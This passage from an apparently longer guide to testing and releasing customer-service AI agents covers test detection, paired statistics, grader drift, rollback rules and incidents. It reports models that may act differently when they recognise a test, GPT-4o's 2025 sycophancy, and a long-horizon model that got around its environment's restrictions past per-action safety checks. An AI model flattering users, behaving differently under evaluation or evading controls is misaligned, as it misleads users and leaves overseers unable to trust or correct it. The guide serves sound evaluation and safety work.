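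The measurements are much less informative about scenarios written from scratch. The conventional tests were exam questions, coding tasks and situations designed to tempt a model into misconduct. None was a customer-service conversation with a simulated user. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A conversation in which a simulated guest asks to cancel a stay has none of those signs, but it may have others, such as an implausibly complete opening message, a made-up email address or a database with only one booking, so it could score anywhere between 5% and 100%.

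A model that recognizes a test when asked won't necessarily suspect one unprompted, or act on the suspicion. The detector identified practically every AIME problem, yet the model's reasoning showed metagaming on only 1.46% of them, and knowing that a math problem comes from a competition doesn't make it easier to solve. Williams and colleagues found that awareness was more likely to influence the model's decisions in alignment tests than in replays. A refund scenario lies somewhere between the two, since an agent that suspects a test could follow the policy more strictly. A low rate of stated suspicion is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning.

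The hotel can measure this for its own scenarios. It could shuffle 200 real refund transcripts with 200 simulated ones, have the candidate's underlying model label each as real or a test and give its reasons, and compare how often the model labels each kind as a test. The hotel should cut each transcript just before the agent decides about the refund, because later clues can't have influenced that decision. If the model labels 6% of the real transcripts and 70% of the simulated ones as tests, the team can use its reasons to choose what to change, such as the guest's opening message. The team can then run both versions of the agent on the scenarios with and without the change. If the candidate's lead shrinks with the change, part of that lead may have come from recognizing the test.

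## Deciding on a release and checking the decision afterwards

The hotel team runs 200 refund scenarios with each of the incumbent and the candidate. The incumbent makes a forbidden promise in 24 of them and the candidate in 12. Before releasing the candidate, the team needs to know whether luck could explain the difference and whether the candidate has become worse at something else. The team should decide what result is good enough before seeing any results, because people who already like a candidate can nearly always find a number that supports it.

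### Nubank's screening procedure

Alcobaça and colleagues describe a fixed routine for testing changes to Nubank's agents:

1. The team states a hypothesis about what a change will do, in a form that the results could contradict.
2. It fixes the screening criterion, which is the result a candidate must achieve.
3. It simulates conversations with the incumbent and keeps them as the baseline for the whole round.
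4. It simulates the candidate with the same settings, including the same mix of customer requests.
5. The same graders score both sets. If the team adds a grader for the new hypothesis, that grader must score the baseline too.
6. A candidate that meets the criterion becomes eligible for a live A/B test. Otherwise the team revises it and compares it with the same incumbent again.

The team compares every candidate in a round with the same incumbent, the agent customers currently use. If it compared each candidate with the one before it, five versions in a row could each lose one point, too little to notice, and the fifth would be five points worse than the incumbent.

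At the hotel, the hypothesis might be that the agent will make fewer forbidden promises if the booking lookup writes the month as a word. The criterion could require that the 95% interval for the reduction is entirely above zero, that wrongful refusals rise by no more than two percentage points, and that no run reveals another guest's data. The limit on refusals rules out an agent that avoids forbidden promises by refusing everyone.

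Naming the main measure in advance also limits false discoveries. If a change has no effect and the team checks five unrelated measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 23%. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested whether added gates stop agents from committing to actions too early. It fixed two measures in advance for each of four combinations of task domain and model, and corrected for all eight tests. In one combination, there were 15 pairs of runs in which only one run acted prematurely. The run without the added gates did so in 11 pairs and the run with them in 4, a difference that was not significant even before the correction (p = 0.12).

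Nubank used its procedure on Card Management, the successor to its card-delivery agent. Its hypotheses were about unnecessary transfers to human support, which a grader found in 22.4% of simulated conversations with the first version. Three of the four revisions did worse, at 28.8%, 34.0% and 34.0%, and the last one lowered the rate to 16.0%. The simulations were useful because they let Nubank reject three bad revisions without involving a customer.

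The improvement is less certain. If each version had 250 simulated conversations, as in the earlier study of the card-delivery agent, the 95% interval for the 6.4-point reduction would run from about −0.5 to 13.3 points. The engineers had also revised the winning prompt using simulated examples, so the prompt may be partly fitted to the simulator. An agent that never transferred anyone would score a perfect 0% on this measure, so a team should also count the customers who needed a person and didn't get one.

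### What 24 failures against 12 can show

If two versions fail at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ in $n$ separate scenarios each, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$(p_A-p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

For the hotel's 12% and 6%, this gives a gain of 6 points with an interval from 0.4 to 11.6. The candidate is probably better, but the improvement could be too small for guests to notice. The candidate would not meet a criterion that required a gain of at least two points with 95% confidence.

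The formula treats the two sets of scenarios as unrelated. If both versions faced the same 200, the team can compare them scenario by scenario:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 174 | 2 |
| Incumbent fails | 14 | 10 |

Only 16 scenarios separate the versions, and the candidate did better in 14 of them. With $b$ scenarios that only the incumbent fails and $c$ that only the candidate fails, the standard error is

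$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

and the interval narrows to between 2.2 and 9.8 points. Pairing helps here because the same ten scenarios defeat both versions. If the two had failed in entirely different scenarios, it would have gained nothing.

Repeated runs reduce a different source of error, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the variation that comes from which questions a test contains. On a set of 164 coding problems, two models that score around 50% have to differ by about 11 points to reach significance if the analysis uses one answer per problem and doesn't pair the two models' results by problem. Pairing the results or averaging over many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

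Suppose run-to-run variation makes up three-quarters of the variance in the hotel's paired differences, and the average gain stays at 6 points. Running each scenario five times with each version would then narrow the interval to between 3.6 and 8.4 points. Even unlimited runs would only narrow it to between 4.1 and 7.9, because the team would still be testing the same 200 scenarios. To narrow it further, the team would need more scenarios.

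The team has to average the runs of each scenario before comparing versions. *AgentRewind* (2026) does this because treating every run as a separate observation makes a statistical test too likely to find a difference. For the hotel, treating the 1,000 pairs as independent would give an interval from 4.3 to 7.7, which is narrower than the evidence allows. According to Xu and colleagues, a typical full test of DoorDash's ordering agent runs 50 scenarios eight times each, so its 400 conversations cover only 50 situations.

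Comparing the incumbent with itself is a good way to check the whole procedure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which single scores from two identical systems differed "significantly" in up to 26% of comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the hotel's standard errors were half their proper size, its correct unpaired interval would run from about −5 to 17 points.

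### Errors that the interval leaves out

These calculations assume that the grader is right. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested that assumption at Amazon with 25 agent configurations. It compared a ranking produced by simulated users and a grader with one based mostly on database checks of whether the agent had completed the task. The two rankings agreed closely overall (correlation 0.94). When two agents' true success rates differed by at least ten points, the grader ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. When the difference was smaller, it did so 31% of the time.

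Part of that 31% may be error in the database-based ranking, since the tasks could barely resolve such small differences. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12% to 50%. But most release decisions concern close pairs, and the hotel's 6-point gain is small enough to make its two versions a close pair.

The question a grader answers also affects how well it detects failures. Three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so the satisfaction ratings did not help identify failures. A grader that saw the tool calls and judged whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task did much better. In a larger set where 40.2% of conversations had failed, only 20.0% of the conversations this grader accepted were failures.

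Changing the grader between measurements can also make the agent appear to improve. The hotel should keep the grader's model and instructions fixed while comparing versions. If it must change either, it should regrade stored transcripts from both versions. DoorDash, like Williams and colleagues, uses the same grader and criteria before and after release.

A frozen grader can still treat two versions unequally. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, applied fixed graders to 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks whose results a program could check. The graders were more likely to accept failed work from a stronger agent, apparently because its mistakes were more convincing. In one comparison, the program's checks showed practically no change (−0.4 points), but two of the three graders showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

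Across 60 comparisons, the graders' scores indicated eight improvements that the checks couldn't establish and missed three that the checks could. Even a grader equally accurate on every version would often disagree with the checks, so these counts don't measure only the effect of unequal accuracy. Li's graders also had only the finished code to grade, whereas the hotel's would have the whole conversation. Still, correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one raised the average comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points, which is a strong reason to label fresh output from each version.

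The hotel can start by reading both transcripts for each of the 16 scenarios on which its versions differed, which would take about an hour and a half. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the other 184, because the grader may have wrongly passed the candidate on some that both versions seemed to handle.

### Nubank's live results

After the simulations, Nubank ran two live tests. Self-service is the share of sessions in which customers finished their business without asking to speak to a person. The satisfaction score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

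| Live comparison | Measure | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card Management against the older Card Delivery agent | Self-service | +4.90 | 4.08 to 5.71 |
| | Satisfaction | +36.69 | 32.81 to 40.57 |
| Card Management with Qwen3.5, an open model, against GPT-5.2 | Self-service | +8.82 | 7.95 to 9.69 |
| | Satisfaction | −1.21 | −3.97 to 1.55 |

Both changes clearly improved self-service, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from simulation. Card Management handles a wider range of requests than Card Delivery did, so some customers who would once have needed a person could now finish with the agent. No team built the same agent without the simulator for comparison. In simulation, one version of Card Management made fewer unnecessary transfers than another, but the first test compared the new agent with the old one, so it didn't show whether the same reduction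 occurred with customers.

Alcobaça and colleagues also report that development time fell from 21.2 days per version to 4.4. The older agent went through ten versions in 212 days and the newer one through five in 22. But the newer agent began with the older one's prompts and tools, and its five versions include the three that did worse than the baseline in simulation. A version tested only in simulation takes less time than one that customers use.

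The second test is better evidence because the agent's job stayed the same. Nubank had screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, which it could hardly have done with live customers. The choice also depended on the team's judgment. Before further work on the prompt, the chosen model failed a check on retrieving status information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the incumbent. The team judged this fixable and reports that prompt changes reduced the failure rate, but doesn't say by how much. To measure how much screening helps, Nubank could test the configuration that scored best in simulation against another acceptable one picked at random.

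The satisfaction result for the second test is also compatible with a drop of almost four points. A company that wants to claim "no loss of satisfaction" should decide beforehand how large a loss it would tolerate, then check that the interval excludes a larger loss.

### Small first stages and a rollback rule

The hotel might first give the candidate to 5% of guests for a week, which would produce 5,000 conversations. At the incumbent's failure rate, these would contain about ten forbidden promises, and reviewers using the two detectors in sequence would find about seven. The company could decide in advance to restore the incumbent if reviewers confirm 16 or more.

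A candidate no worse than the incumbent would trigger this rule about 0.3% of the time. One that failed five times as often would almost certainly trigger it, but one that failed twice as often would do so only 37% of the time. A small first stage can therefore catch a much worse candidate, but it is nearly useless for confirming an improvement. To confirm one, the hotel could split a full week's traffic equally between the two versions. If the candidate halves the failure rate, reviewers should find about 72 forbidden promises from the incumbent and 36 from the candidate, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This assumes that the detectors catch the same share of failures in both versions.

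### Tests that lose their value

Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally good wordings of the hotel agent's prompt on the same scenarios. If each score varies between reruns with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the 20 will look almost four points better than average by luck. Two points is realistic, since a combined score at Nubank had a standard deviation of 2.2 across six reruns of one unchanged configuration. The engineer may also have chosen a wording that happens to suit the guests in these scenarios.

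The team should hold out some scenarios that nobody uses while writing prompts, and run them once on the chosen version. All variants of one original failure should stay together, either in the held-out set or in the set used for writing prompts. Otherwise the engineer will effectively have seen the held-out cases. Each time the engineer edits the prompt because of a disappointing held-out score, those scenarios lose some of their value, so the team has to replace them with newer ones.

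Tuning an agent for its current model can also make a good replacement look bad. When DoorDash replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini 3.5 Flash in its ordering agent, test scores at first fell sharply. Xu and colleagues traced this to prompts written around Sonnet's behavior and to differences in how the models formatted tool calls. After small fixes, Flash matched Sonnet's quality and cut response time by 35%. A company that rejected models based on their first scores would tend to keep its existing model.

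A regression suite causes problems if tests are added but never removed. If a sound agent passes each of 200 tests 99% of the time, it will pass all 200 in only 13% of attempts. If one failure blocks a release, engineers will learn to rerun the suite until it passes. Adding easy tests also lowers the average failure rate without any improvement in the agent. If the hotel adds 200 scenarios that every version passes, the candidate's failure rate drops from 6% to 3%.

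The hotel needs a rule for retiring tests. It could remove a test when the policy or tool the test depends on no longer exists. It could move a test to a quarterly run when several agent versions in a row have passed every trial and another test covers the same decision. Tests for rare, serious failures, such as revealing a card number, should stay in the main suite even if no version has failed them for years.

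Running only some of the tests can reduce the cost further. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups past runs of coding agents by outcome, then chooses the tasks whose recorded steps are most typical of each group. Running 10% of the tasks used about 90% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, and the median error in the estimated success rate stayed below 5%. That is accurate enough to catch a badly broken version during the day's work, but not to confirm a 6-point gain on its own. Typical tasks are also unlikely to reveal unusual failures, so the hotel should run the full suite before a release.

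Users also adapt to the agent. If guests discover that mentioning an illness gets them a refund, more of them will mention one. If the new agent refuses more firmly, some guests will argue for longer and others will phone straight away. Scenarios written from last year's transcripts don't cover these changes, so the team should draw new production samples after every large release and add scenarios from them. Where it is safe, the team can also keep a small random group of guests on the old version for a month or two, to separate slow effects of the new agent from seasonal changes.

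### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that did well in most tests but failed in use. OpenAI began rolling out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

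Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, although several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the new version because it gave more weight to the favorable test results than to the testers' unease.

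By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped tip the model toward agreeing with people. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally get good ratings, and testing it on more users would only have measured its popularity more precisely. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

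OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality could block a release, even on the strength of expert judgment alone and even when A/B results looked good.
- Some releases would have an earlier trial with volunteers.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

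The change to what can block a release addresses the mistake most directly, because the testers had noticed something and the process gave their doubts too little weight. But it could also let a vague feeling hold up a good version indefinitely. The hotel could let a reviewer pause a release for three days. In that time, the team would look for examples of whatever seems wrong and either write a test for it or record why it went ahead with the release.

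### Incidents that became tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it kept trying when it met an obstacle, and sometimes found ways around the restrictions on its environment. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. Some of OpenAI's safety controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a forbidden result that the model reached through steps that each looked acceptable.

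OpenAI paused access and built new adversarial tests from the failures it had observed. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity, and restored limited access.

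OpenAI says that improving on the tests made from incidents led to safer behavior in deployment, but it publishes no rates. It also notes that the model didn't always attempt the same action again in the replays. A team therefore learns little about its safeguards from a replay without an unwanted action. The useful figure is the share of actual attempts that the safeguards caught.

If the hotel's agent begins to handle refund disputes that last two weeks, six-message test scenarios won't show whether it still remembers on day ten what it told the guest on day one. The team should first let the agent handle these disputes for a few guests, under close monitoring, and turn whatever goes wrong into longer scenarios before more guests use the service.

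### Owners, cadence and cost

A company of the hotel's size doesn't need a large department for this work, but each task needs a named owner. The hours here are invented:

| Task | Owner | When | Weekly or per-release effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read flagged and random transcripts | Head of guest support | Every week | 25 hours |
| Write scenarios and retire old ones | Agent engineer | Every week | 4 hours |
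| Check the grader against people's labels | A reviewer who doesn't build the agent | Every candidate | 5 hours |
| Run the full suite | Agent engineer | Every change to the model, prompt or tools | 1,000 conversations per version |
| Approve, stop or reverse a release | Service manager | Every release | 1 hour |

The simulated conversations take little money or time compared with the rest of the work. Bodhwani and colleagues put the cost of simulating and grading at a few cents per transcript, so 1,000 transcripts would cost less than $100. At Nubank's speed, they would take less than two hours.

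Building the system takes more work. At DoorDash, platform engineers worked inside the agent's team to build the storage, grading and labeling tools, which are now becoming a service for other teams. The hotel would do better to buy such tools and have its own engineers work on scenarios and simulated bookings.

Some checks should run after specific events instead of on a schedule. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend re-auditing the simulator and grader whenever the configuration changes, because results from one setup may not hold for another. A new model from the hotel's supplier counts as a configuration change, even if nobody at the hotel edited a prompt.

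Xu and colleagues give a rare account of one problem from detection through release and later monitoring. DoorDash automatically grades 2,000 sessions a day, and the daily scores showed that its ordering agent had begun using internal tool names and phrases such as "reorder skill" with customers. Engineers rewrote the instructions and tested them on the scenarios most likely to produce this language, and its rate fell by 11%. In a full run, they found no harm elsewhere that they could attribute to the change. Monitoring of live sessions after release showed a marked improvement, though the account gives no figure.

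Suppose a reviewer at the hotel confirms on Tuesday that the agent has told guests breakfast is included when it isn't. The head of guest support samples more conversations and finds that the error affects 2% of guests. By Thursday the engineer has written a scenario, checked that the incumbent fails it in most runs, and added it to the release suite as a blocking test. The candidate due out on Friday fails it too, so the release stops automatically. Only the service manager can lift the block, and she has to record her reason and the team's deadline for fixing the fault.
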